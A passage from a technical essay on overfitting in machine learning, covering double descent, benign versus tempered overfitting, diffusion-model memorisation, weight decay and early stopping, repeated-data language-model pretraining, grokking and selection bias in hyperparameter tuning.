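The earlier example of polynomials fitted to 20 noisy points also extends past the threshold. Polson and Sokolov raised the degree to 50, always taking the smallest-norm coefficients, and found that the test error peaked near degree 20 and fell again beyond about degree 30. They conclude that one can over-parametrise instead of searching for the best degree. That goes too far, because the improvement they describe is over degree 20, the worst case, whereas the search would find degree 5.

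### The founding experiments

Physicists and statisticians had seen such peaks long before. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work on linear classifiers from as early as 1989. The name "double descent" and most of the current interest come from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They proposed one curve for many kinds of model, with the textbook U-shape on the left and a second descent on the right.

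Their clearest example is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training it is linear regression on random features. They fitted it to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak. The norm of the coefficients peaked where the error did and then shrank, which agrees with the linear theory. In a small illustration with ten data points, the norm fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

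They also trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Since the network has ten outputs, they expected the threshold at about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, and test error peaked there. A network of that size has only about 50 hidden units.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues repeated the exercise with designs that practitioners used. They varied the width of an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18, a standard image classifier), a five-layer convolutional network, and a six-layer transformer for translation. They trained the image networks for 4,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser or for 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, normally without weight decay or dropout. To add label noise, they gave a chosen share of the training examples a random wrong label before training began.

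| Task | Network | Wrong labels added | Peak in test error as width grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 categories | ResNet18 | none | no, a plateau |
| Photographs, 10 categories | ResNet18 | 5–20% | yes |
| Photographs, 10 categories | Convolutional, gradient descent | none | no |
| Photographs, 10 categories | Convolutional, gradient descent | 10–20% | yes |
| Photographs, 10 categories | Convolutional, Adam, no data augmentation | none | yes |
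| Photographs, 100 categories | ResNet18 or convolutional | none | yes |
| Translation | Transformer | none | yes |

More label noise made the peak higher. Label noise, data augmentation and larger training sets all moved the peak towards wider networks, because each makes the training data harder to fit. The peak therefore does not occur at a fixed ratio of parameters to examples. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it occurs where the effective model complexity, the largest number of examples the training procedure can fit, matches the number of examples in the training set.

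They think the peak in test error occurs because the labels are hard for that kind of network to fit, even if they contain no noise. Labels from a deterministic rule that looked random to the network would produce the same peak. Hastie and colleagues' results for regressions with missing features also support this view.

Their informal explanation for the peak is that, at the threshold, the network has essentially one way to fit the data, so forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions everywhere. A wider network has many ways to fit the data, and gradient descent tends to find one where the wrong labels do little damage to other predictions. In support of this, they found that averaging several networks helped most near the threshold, as one would expect if the errors there were mainly variance.

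Their general hypothesis is that increasing effective complexity always lowers test error well below and well above the threshold, but may raise it in between. The hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands, because they have no rule for how wide that middle interval should be.

As in linear regression, larger training sets sometimes hurt performance. For some sizes of transformer, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss on translation than training on 4,000. For some convolutional networks, training on four times as many photographs did not improve performance. Both effects occurred only in networks near their threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt when they stopped training at the best moment.

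### Does the peak come from how one counts parameters?

The strongest challenge concerns models other than deep networks. Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent in random forests. They first let a single tree grow more leaves until it fitted the data, then averaged more and more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues noticed that the second descent began exactly where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and they could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. In the boosting experiment, Belkin and colleagues added rounds of boosting until the training error was about zero, then averaged independent boosted models, and the second descent again began at the switch.

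For random features, the change is implicit. Curth and colleagues prove that when $p$ exceeds $n$, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to compressing the $p$ features into $n$ combinations without using the labels, then fitting ordinary least squares to those combinations. Features beyond the $n$th therefore improve the combinations but add no fitted coefficients. By varying the number of combinations kept, Curth and colleagues produced peaks at values of $p$ other than $n$, and even curves with several peaks.

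I think the criticism is decisive for forests and boosting, where the experimenter chose when to switch. It is weaker for random features, because someone who keeps adding features and always applies the same rule gets the peak in test error without switching. The two-step procedure explains why the error falls afterwards.

Comesaña Cimadevila (2025) tested the criticism in *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* by predicting from the genomes of 500 tuberculosis samples whether the bacteria resist the drug isoniazid. Adding leaves to a decision tree and then adding more trees gave double descent. With a limit of 500 leaves, the squared error peaked at 0.145 for a single tree and fell to about 0.10 for a forest of 50. Adding only leaves or only trees gave no second descent. With one tree, the error fell from 0.137 at 2 leaves to 0.107 at 20, then rose to 0.194 at 500. With 100 leaves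 per tree, it fell steadily from 0.136 to 0.097 as the forest grew.

These results point in the same direction as those of Curth and colleagues, but the measurements are shaky. A single tree with up to 500 leaves scored 0.145 in one experiment and 0.194 in the other, a difference larger than the peak. Boosting for 200 rounds instead of 10 lowered the error in one experiment and raised it in the other. All the results come from one random seed and one split of the data. The data table also has 765,413 rows, about one per mutation, so if the split was by row, mutations from one patient's sample may be in both the training and test sets.

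Allerbo and Schön object that Curth and colleagues' complexity measure is tied to the test error by construction. They reran the original experiments using feature-similarity complexity instead, and the second descent remained for random features and forests. By this measure, a forest becomes more complex as it gains trees, so the two groups disagree about whether the forest experiment increased complexity along a single axis throughout.

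Allerbo and Schön also raise a problem with Belkin and colleagues' neural network experiment. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, while above it, every network started from random weights. On the digits, the second descent began exactly at this change, and Allerbo and Schön suspect that the change caused it. However, Belkin and colleagues had disclosed the procedure and included a run with random starting weights at every size. The results were noisier, but the double descent was still clear. Allerbo and Schön also found double descent when they trained networks on small photographs with random starting weights throughout, and they got a second descent in boosted trees by varying only their depth.

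Double descent in width still holds for deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width and used the same default method of setting the initial weights at every size, so neither criticism applies to their curves. Researchers still disagree about whether the wider networks are more complex. When Allerbo and Schön plotted error against their own measure of complexity, the second descent for networks disappeared, because complexity eventually fell as width grew. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the effective number of parameters to networks trained on photographs. Past the threshold, the number used at the training inputs kept rising, while the number used at new inputs fell, as effective dimensionality does in Wilson's plots.

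The dispute over how to measure complexity matters less for choosing a network's width than for assessing the classical claim that complexity causes overfitting. Double descent contradicts that claim if complexity means the parameter count, but may not if it means one of these other measures.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A falling curve does not tell us how good the largest models become. A network past its threshold has fitted every wrong label in its training set, and the cost of doing so may be anything from nothing to ruin. Theorists classify interpolating methods by what happens to the population error $R_n$ as the number of noisy training examples $n$ grows without limit:

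- Overfitting is benign if $R_n$ approaches the noise floor $R^*$.
- It is tempered if $R_n$ settles at a finite level above $R^*$.
- It is catastrophic if $R_n$ grows without limit or, in classification, if the model ends up no better than guessing.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions for the benign case with the smallest-norm solution. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and define two effective ranks of the directions after the $k$th:

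$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

Both $r_k$ and $R_k$ measure how many directions effectively share the variance that remains after removing the $k$ strongest directions. Overfitting is benign if $r_0$ is small compared with $n$ and, for some small $k$, $r_k$ and $R_k$ are large compared with $n$. A few directions then hold most of the signal, and a very large number of weak ones can absorb the noise.

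For example, a training set might have 1,000 examples whose features have variance 1 in ten directions and variance 0.0001 in a million others. Then $r_0$ is 110 and, with $k = 10$, both $r_k$ and $R_k$ are a million. The model fits the noise in every label by making small adjustments along the million weak directions. In those directions a new input is almost unrelated to the training inputs, so the adjustments barely affect its prediction. The noise adds about 1% of $\sigma^2$ to the error. If the signal lies in the ten strong directions, the fit also loses a little under 1% of it. Isotropic features have no strong directions, so at $g = 10$ the model loses nine-tenths of the signal, although the noise adds little error.

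These conditions are demanding and depend on details such as the data distribution. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to solutions that minimise other norms, which matters because different training methods select different solutions. It also shows that, even for well-studied norms, whether overfitting is benign can differ sharply between normally distributed data and other data. Results for Gaussian inputs are therefore weak evidence about photographs or text.

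*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) introduced the category of tempered overfitting and gave conditions for all three categories in kernel regression. The outcome depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues shrink, which determines how much more readily the method fits smooth patterns than irregular ones. If the $i$th eigenvalue falls like $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the error of an interpolating fit tends to about $\alpha\sigma^2$, so overfitting is tempered. If the eigenvalues shrink faster than any power of $i$, overfitting is catastrophic, because there are too few weak patterns to absorb the noise. Overfitting is benign only when the eigenvalues shrink very slowly, with $\alpha$ near 1.

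One can test a method for this by training it to interpolation on increasingly large training sets with, say, 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels wrong. Plotting the error it approaches at each noise level gives a curve that *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* calls a noise profile. A benign method stays at the floor at every noise level. A catastrophic one does no better than random guessing as soon as there is any noise. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is tempered. In the earlier two-category example, its error was 9.5% with 5% of labels wrong, and with 20% wrong it would be 32%, against a floor of 20%.

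The deep networks people use in practice are also tempered by this test. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, since test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, but they used only one training set size and so can't show the limit of test error as the training set grows. Interpolating noisy labels therefore does some harm to ordinary networks, though not disastrous harm, and the size of any excess error should depend on how noisy the labels are.

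### Diffusion models

In diffusion models, an important kind of network, test error falls a second time as the model grows but stays well above its earlier minimum. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. It is trained to predict the random noise that has been added to a real image. Large diffusion models trained for too long reproduce their training images, although predicting noise is a regression problem and might be expected to follow the usual test-error curve.

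Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, attribute the difference to the number of times training uses each image. They paired each of $n$ small greyscale photographs of faces with $m$ fixed noise samples and trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters. As the networks grew, the test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but levelled off above its first minimum. The peak came roughly where the number of parameters equalled $nmd$, where $d$ is the number of pixels per image. For 2,048 images of 32 by 32 pixels with 8 noise samples each, that is about 17 million parameters.

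They also solved a simpler model with random features exactly. In this model, the test loss starts to rise when $p$ is near $n$, long before the peak at $p = nm$. With $m = 1$, the loss past the peak drops below its earlier minimum, as in ordinary regression. The loss past the peak gets worse as $m$ grows, already visibly at $m = 2$.

The $m$ noisy versions of one image form a cluster, and the best prediction anywhere in the cluster points back to that image. A network that predicts the noise perfectly for the training images has therefore learned to restore those images, not what faces look like. In ordinary regression, both bias and variance can fall past the peak in test error, but here only the variance fell. The bias rose because larger networks came closer to the predictor that restores the training images. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting.

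Real training runs pair each image with thousands of noise samples. For a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs and about 2,000 samples each, the $nmd$ rule would put the peak near 300 billion parameters, far more than any network trained on that set has. Practitioners would then see only the rising part of the curve. Urfin and colleagues warn that the rule may not hold at that scale, and they trained their networks on only one dataset. The harm also depends on training to the end. With early stopping, the peak and the plateau both vanished, and the largest networks had the lowest test loss.

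### Why language-model studies rarely show a peak

Studies of language models usually find that error declines smoothly as the models grow, without the peak seen in double descent. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point to two well-known studies of language models and one of vision transformers, and suggest that regularisation explains the missing peak. Practitioners regularise their models deliberately and also stop training early, and either can flatten the peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar regard double descent as an edge case that model builders seldom need to worry about.

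Belkin and colleagues gave a simpler reason for large image collections. By their rule of thumb, a network needs about as many parameters as training examples times outputs to interpolate. ImageNet has about a million photographs and a thousand categories, so a network would need about a billion parameters to interpolate it. Many networks of the time had fewer, so they were still to the left of the peak in test error.

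The same argument applies more strongly to language models. A model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, is trained on 20 billion tokens and predicts each one from perhaps 50,000 possibilities. The rule would put its threshold at $10^{15}$ parameters, a million times its size. The rule is crude, but the gap is so large that its errors hardly matter. The model is also trained on most of its text only once, so it has little chance to memorise it. The smooth decline shows that larger models predict better when data is plentiful, but it doesn't show what would happen if they were trained until they fitted all their training data.

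A study that tries only a few widths can also miss a peak because, as Belkin and colleagues note, the peak occupies a narrow range of sizes. Testing only one width, near the threshold, could instead make a whole class of networks look prone to overfitting when wider and narrower ones are fine. Nakkiran and colleagues did find a peak in translation transformers trained for 80,000 steps on no more than 200,000 sentence pairs.

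## How regularisation and training length change the result

A large network can have a higher test error than a smaller one when both use the same settings, but a lower test error when the settings are tuned for each size. Most of the double-descent experiments used the same settings for every width, with no weight decay and a long training run. To show that size itself harms generalisation, an experiment would have to tune weight decay and training length for each size and still find higher test error in the larger networks.

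### What weight decay and early stopping leave out

Linear regression trained by gradient descent shows how both methods work, because we can solve for the whole course of training. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) did this in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* by splitting the weights into directions that evolve independently. Let $h_j$ be the sum of the squared training inputs along direction $j$, which is $n$ times the variance $\lambda_j$ in the double-descent formulas. Least squares estimates the true weight $\beta_j$ with a random error of variance $\sigma^2/h_j$, so the larger $h_j$ is, the more strongly the data determine the weight in that direction.

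Gradient descent approaches that estimate gradually. Suppose it starts from zero and minimises half the sum of the squared errors. After a training time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps), it has covered a share $1 - e^{-h_j t}$ of the distance, and the expected squared error in the weight is

$$\underbrace{\beta_j^2\, e^{-2h_j t}}_{\text{signal not yet learned}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{h_j}\left(1 - e^{-h_j t}\right)^2}_{\text{noise already learned}}$$

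Training learns a strongly determined direction, one with a large $h_j$, quickly and with little noise, while a weakly determined direction takes much longer and ends up with far more noise. The example below has two directions, with $h = 100$ and $h = 0.1$, a true weight of 1 in each, and noise of variance 1. If new inputs have variance 1 in both directions, the total below is the population error above the noise floor.

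| Training time | Error, strong direction | Error, weak direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4.13 | 4.14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10.00 | 10.01 |

The training error falls the whole time. The total error is lowest near $t = 1$, when gradient descent has learned the strong direction completely and a tenth of the weak one. In a single direction, the best time to stop is

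$$t^* = \frac{1}{h_j}\ln\left(1 + \frac{h_j\beta_j^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

so cleaner labels justify longer training.

Weight decay gives nearly the same result as early stopping. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ to the loss multiplies each least-squares estimate by $h_j/(h_j + \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 1$, the fit keeps 99% of the estimate in the strong direction and 9% in the weak one, and the total error is again 0.92. Stopping each direction at its own best time would match the best weight decay exactly, but in practice all directions must share one stopping time. In the example that Advani and his coauthors worked out, early stopping gave an error at most 3% higher than the best weight decay.

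Early stopping works this well only if the initial weights are small. With more weights than examples, the training inputs do not vary in some directions. In those directions $h_j = 0$, and gradient descent never changes the weight. The weight keeps its random initial value however long training runs, which adds to the error on new inputs. Weight decay removes this initial value because the penalty shrinks every weight, including those the training data do not constrain.

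### The best size depends on when training stops

In the linear model, training too long does the most damage when the number of weights equals the number of examples, for the same reason that the variance peaks there in the double-descent formulas. Advani and colleagues checked whether nonlinear networks behave the same way. They labelled 300 examples using a small random teacher network with 15 inputs and 30 hidden units, and added noise as strong as the signal. They trained student networks of many sizes on those examples, first adjusting only the output weights and later the weights of both layers.

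| Weights trained | Size with the worst overtraining | Best size if stopped at the best time | Best size after very long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | about 300 hidden units | 16,326, the largest tried | about 60 |
| Both layers | about 19 hidden units (300 weights) | 34,430 | about 5 |

Students with more than a few dozen hidden units appear to overfit these data only when they are trained for a very long time. If each student's training stops when it performs best, the best student has over a thousand times as many hidden units as the teacher. The same pattern appeared in networks trained to tell 1,024 handwritten sevens and nines apart, although those networks trained for only 5,000 epochs and the overtraining was milder.

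The amount of noise also matters. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the largest student predicted best without early stopping. With labels that were almost pure noise, smaller students did better after long training, and even the best stopping time could not make the large ones predict well. The best stopping time in these experiments was the one with the lowest error on new examples. A practitioner has to estimate it from a validation set, which adds some error.

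### Tuning the penalty at every size

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2020) proves that, for linear regression with isotropic features, the peak in test error disappears when the best weight decay is chosen for each training set size and model size. With this tuning, the expected test error never rises as the training set grows. It also never rises as the model grows, where model size is the number of dimensions onto which the inputs are randomly projected.

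The earlier regression with 100 features, a signal strength of 5 and noise of variance 1 shows how large the effect is. Using a formula from Advani and colleagues for the best penalty, the errors above the noise floor are:

| Training examples | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With the best penalty, going from 50 to 90 examples reduces the error by a third instead of raising it. The penalty makes little difference far from the threshold, so omitting it from a comparison distorts the results for some sizes much more than for others.

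The best $\gamma$ in this example is $\sigma^2 p/r^2$, which is 20 for 100 features and would be 200 for 1,000. It grows with $p$ because the same total signal $r^2$ is spread over more features, leaving less signal in each weight while the noise stays the same. A penalty tuned on a small model would therefore be too weak for a large one.

Nakkiran and his coauthors observed that well-chosen weight decay also removed the peak for random features and for convolutional networks trained on photographs in 100 categories, but they have no proof for random features or for neural networks of any kind. They also constructed a data distribution on which regression gets worse with more examples even with the best penalty, so tuning weight decay does not guarantee that error falls steadily for all data.

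The best penalty strength can also be hard to find. *Regularization-wise double descent* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) shows in theory and in experiments that test error can fall, rise and fall again as the penalty gets stronger. A researcher who tries only three or four neighbouring values may find the shallower of the two dips and wrongly attribute the remaining error to the model.

### Plain networks with many regularisers

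People most often accuse neural networks of overfitting on tabular data, such as medical records or loan applications. Networks are usually compared there with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In 2021, Kadra, Lindauer, Hutter and Grabocka tested whether multilayer perceptrons lose to boosted trees on such data because people regularise them badly. They kept the network fixed at nine layers of 512 units, which is large for most of the 40 datasets they used. For each dataset, they used up to four days of computing to search for which of 13 regularisation methods to apply and how strongly to apply each.

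In the overall comparison, the tuned perceptrons beat both newer network designs made for tables and XGBoost, a popular implementation of boosted trees. They also clearly beat the same network without the regularisers. This last comparison is the most relevant to overfitting because the two networks have the same size and design. It shows that much of the plain network's error could be avoided without making the network smaller. Some of that avoidable error may have had causes other than overfitting, because several of the 13 methods, such as batch normalisation and skip connections, also make a deep network easier to train, and others average several networks.

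Later benchmarks weaken the case that regularised perceptrons generally beat boosted trees. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared tuned models on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training examples, and found that tree-based models did better, though their search for perceptrons covered far fewer regularisers. In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues compared 19 methods on 176 datasets. On many of them, networks and boosted trees differed negligibly, or the choice between them mattered less than lightly tuning the trees. The ranking remains open and probably depends on the datasets and on how much each model is tuned. It doesn't affect the comparison between regularised and unregularised perceptrons.

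### Training language models on repeated text

Developers of language models used to train on each piece of text about once. Computing power now grows faster than the supply of good text, so they increasingly repeat it. In 2023, Muennighoff and coauthors found that up to four epochs over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that the benefit of further epochs then faded. Their formula counts $U$ unique tokens repeated $R$ extra times as

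$$\hat{D} = U\left(1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right)$$

tokens of fresh text, where $R^*$ is a fitted constant. More repetition can never raise the predicted loss, however far it goes. The group had removed most of the runs that overfitted before fitting the formula.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied training runs in which repeating the data does harm. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. At first they kept weight decay at the customary 0.1 and tuned only the learning rate and the number of epochs. The 1.4-billion-parameter model then had a higher validation loss than the 600-million-parameter model. When they trained every size for four epochs, training loss fell as the models grew but validation loss eventually rose, as one would expect if the larger models were overfitting.

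They then also tuned weight decay separately for each size. With the optimiser they used, a weight decay of 3.2 at a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks every weight by 0.32% each step.

| Parameters | Best epochs at weight decay 0.1 | Best epochs, all tuned | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

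With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss. The losses closely follow the curve $0.05/N^{1.02} + 3.43$, where $N is the number of parameters in billions. The curve falls from about 3.8 for the smallest model to 3.47 for the largest, which has seven parameters per token of text and needs a weight decay about 30 times the usual value. The comparison is flawed because the 1.4-billion-parameter model has only 16 layers while the 600-million one has 24, so they differ in shape as well as size. But the 16-layer shape did well once weight decay was high enough.

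Averaging the predictions of several models worked even better than enlarging one. The group estimated that a single model could never get below a loss of 3.43 on these data, whereas an average of many 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34. The estimate for the average fell to 3.27 when each model trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. Each model then overfitted more, but averaging cancels much of the noise that each has fitted. The best amount of regularisation therefore also depends on whether a model will be used alone or averaged with others.

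Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put a number on the harm from repetition. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. In the simplest version of their formula, the loss is what the same amount of fresh text would give plus a penalty for overfitting:

$$\text{penalty} = P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

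For a fixed $P$, doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, and the penalty grows faster in more flexible versions of the formula. This supports the view that larger models overfit repeated text more. But $P$ depends on the training settings. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut $P$ by about 70%.

The larger model can also perform better despite its larger penalty. On 500 million unique tokens, a model with 700 million parameters reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 18.48 after five epochs but 20.44 after ten. With the compute used for those ten epochs, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs reached 17.73. In this case, the sensible response to overfitting was to train a model three times the size for fewer epochs. Muennighoff and coauthors had recommended the opposite, smaller models with more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement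 to a baseline that Muennighoff's group had taken from other people's training runs and that fitted the group's own runs poorly.

In single-epoch training, where there is little overfitting to prevent, a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every computing budget. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that the best weight decay rose with the number of epochs, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes work on a 600-million-parameter model in which stronger weight decay and another regulariser, hiding some of the input tokens, each lowered validation loss.

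The weight decay a model needs also depends on the rest of the training procedure. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tuned the batch size (the number of text sequences per training step) along with the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, using a billion unique tokens.

| Parameters | Lowest loss, 512 sequences per step | Lowest loss, 64 sequences per step | Best epochs at 64 |
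|---|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 | 112 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 | 32 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 | 20 |

Small batches give noisier gradients, which probably act as regularisation. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a lower training loss with 512 sequences per step than with 64, but a higher validation loss. Reducing the batch below 64 did not help further, because the extra steps lowered the training loss without improving predictions. At 64 sequences, the best weight decay stayed at 0.3 throughout training, so tuning it mattered much less than at 512.

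This qualifies the result of Kim and colleagues, but batch size can't fully explain the difference. They also used 64 sequences per step and still needed a weight decay of 1.6 for a model with the same ratio of parameters to tokens. They repeated the text in the same order every epoch, whereas Min reshuffled it, and reshuffling alone lowered the loss of Min's largest model from 3.011 to 2.977. Three further changes together lowered it to 2.946 and moved the best stopping point from epoch 20 to epoch 32: cutting the documents into new sequences each epoch, using the same table of token vectors at the model's input and output, and applying weight decay to that table.

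### Grokking

Early stopping is based on the assumption that once validation error stops improving, further training will not help. Grokking is an exception. Power and coauthors introduced the name in a 2022 paper on small networks trained on tables of arithmetic. One network, trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, got nearly all its training examples right within about 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half was still poor. That accuracy also became nearly perfect, but only after close to a million steps.

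A researcher who stopped training at step 10,000 would see a very large generalisation gap and report that the network had memorised its training data and learned nothing else. But no earlier checkpoint predicts better, and the later checkpoint that does predict better fits the training examples just as well. Judged by accuracy, neither checkpoint shows that the network at step 10,000 overfits in Mitchell's sense. The network has not finished training, although the researcher could not tell that from its training accuracy.

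The linear model offers a partial explanation. In a direction where the training inputs do not vary, the data exert no pull on the weight, and with weight decay it shrinks as

$$w_j(t) = w_j(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.001$ and $h = 1$ in all the other directions. By $t = 10$, the model fits its training data almost as well as it ever will. The leftover initial weights still cause error on new inputs. That error takes until about $t = 350$ to halve and keeps falling long after that, so the test error improves while the training error barely changes. The effect is larger when the initial weights are larger and the weight decay is weaker. Power and coauthors found weight decay to be the most effective of the changes they tried for getting their networks to generalise from less data. But the linear model does not reproduce the sudden jump in accuracy.

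Some of the suddenness of grokking may come from the choice of measure. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work in which plots of loss look much less striking than plots of accuracy, and other work that found steady progress inside a network before its accuracy jumped. They regard grokking as mostly a curiosity of small algorithmic datasets. The delay tends to shrink as the dataset grows, and attempts to find standard grokking in realistic tasks had failed. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data, but only by making the initial weights far larger than usual, which agrees with the linear calculation.

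Grokking is therefore a good reason to be careful with small, noiseless, rule-based tasks, where a network that seems to have memorised its data may need only more training steps and some weight decay to generalise. It does little to justify training every network a thousand times longer than usual.

### What a comparison at default settings misses

Default settings usually come from particular model sizes and amounts of data, so they suit some models in a comparison better than others. Kim and colleagues tested how this affects a comparison of model sizes. They tuned weight decay on their smallest model, which gave 0.8, and used that value for all the larger ones, retuning only the learning rate and epochs. The loss no longer fell steadily with size. When they carried over the smallest model's 16 epochs and retuned the other settings, the benefit of size levelled off much sooner. A researcher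 who had tuned only the smallest model, a common choice because it takes less compute, would have found apparent evidence against large models that was caused by the tuning.

Min's results show the same distortion. Tripling the model from 474 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the best loss by 0.116 at 64 sequences per step, but by only 0.012 at 512. The smaller improvement is not much more than the standard deviation of 0.008 that Kim and colleagues found between repeated runs of one of their own models. The larger batch size is closer to common practice, and with it the extra billion parameters appear to bring almost no benefit.

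Comparing models after the same amount of training can also mislead. Kim and colleagues found that with strong weight decay, the loss fell slowly for most of the run, then dropped quickly near the end to below that of the weakly regularised model. Halfway through, the weakly regularised model still had the lower loss, so a comparison at that point would have favoured the model that finished worse.

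A comparison at fixed settings still shows what happens when people enlarge a model and change nothing else. The best settings may also be impractical. Extrapolating far beyond the models in the experiments, Min estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens would need about 214 epochs to get close to its lowest loss, which would take 6,144 processors more than 22 years. Meeting a deadline would require larger batches or fewer epochs, and the best model size under those limits may differ from the best size without them.

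## Overfitting the validation set while tuning

A fair comparison of models requires tuning, but tuning can overfit the validation set. The lowest validation error in a search is partly due to luck, so it usually underestimates the selected model's error on new data. Less often, the search also ends with a configuration that does worse on new data than one it had already found.

### Why the best score is too high

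Suppose 30 configurations all have a true accuracy of 90%, and someone measures each on 1,000 validation examples. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000}$, or 0.95 percentage points. The search selects the highest score, which is highest only by chance. The largest of 30 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 2.04 standard errors above zero, so the selected configuration scores about 91.9% on average, 1.9 points above its true accuracy.

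In practice, the errors are correlated because every configuration faces the same examples. If the validation set contains unusually many blurred photographs, all the scores fall together. This shared error can't affect which configuration wins, and it averages out to zero over many validation sets. Only the rest of the error inflates the winner's score. If the errors of any two configurations have correlation $\rho$, the formula in *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives

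$$\text{inflation} = \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables. For a correlation of 0.8, the inflation in the example drops to about 0.9 points.

| Configurations tried | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 30 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
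| 100 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of configurations, and using four times as many validation examples halves it. It is also smaller when some configurations really are better than others. Suppose the true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are independent. The best of 30 scores is then about 4.5 points above the average score, with 3.7 points due to a better configuration and 0.8 due to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the general form of this split. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the same bias in randomised experiments was largest for small samples and near-ties.

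The measured inflation varies accordingly. Fregonara and colleagues chose the best of 30 configurations on the same data that gave the final score. Compared with choosing on separate data, this raised the score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points for classifiers of small photographs, but by 1.3 to 2.8 points for language models judging whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset of 2,767 examples in total.

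A search often involves more choices than its stated number of configurations. *GeNeX* (2026) points out that each validation check during a training run is another chance to select a model, so 30 configurations with 20 checks each give 600 scores to choose from, although scores from the same run are usually highly correlated. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) adds the informal choices people make while preparing data, such as how to fill in missing values. Someone who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best score has tuned a hyperparameter, often without realising or reporting it.

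### When more tuning makes predictions worse

Tuning can make predictions worse, as well as inflate the validation score, if it selects a configuration that isn't the best one. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* using kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to each training example. A simple version has one hyperparameter for how quickly similarity fades with distance, and a flexible version has one for every input variable. Both also have a hyperparameter for regularisation strength.

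They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 examples each from an artificial source and tuned the flexible version on each set, reducing its four-fold cross-validation error step by step. The average cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the average test error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. The model class could do much better. With 4,096 training examples and hyperparameters tuned on the true error, it misclassified 12.50% of new examples, close to the noise floor of 12.38%.

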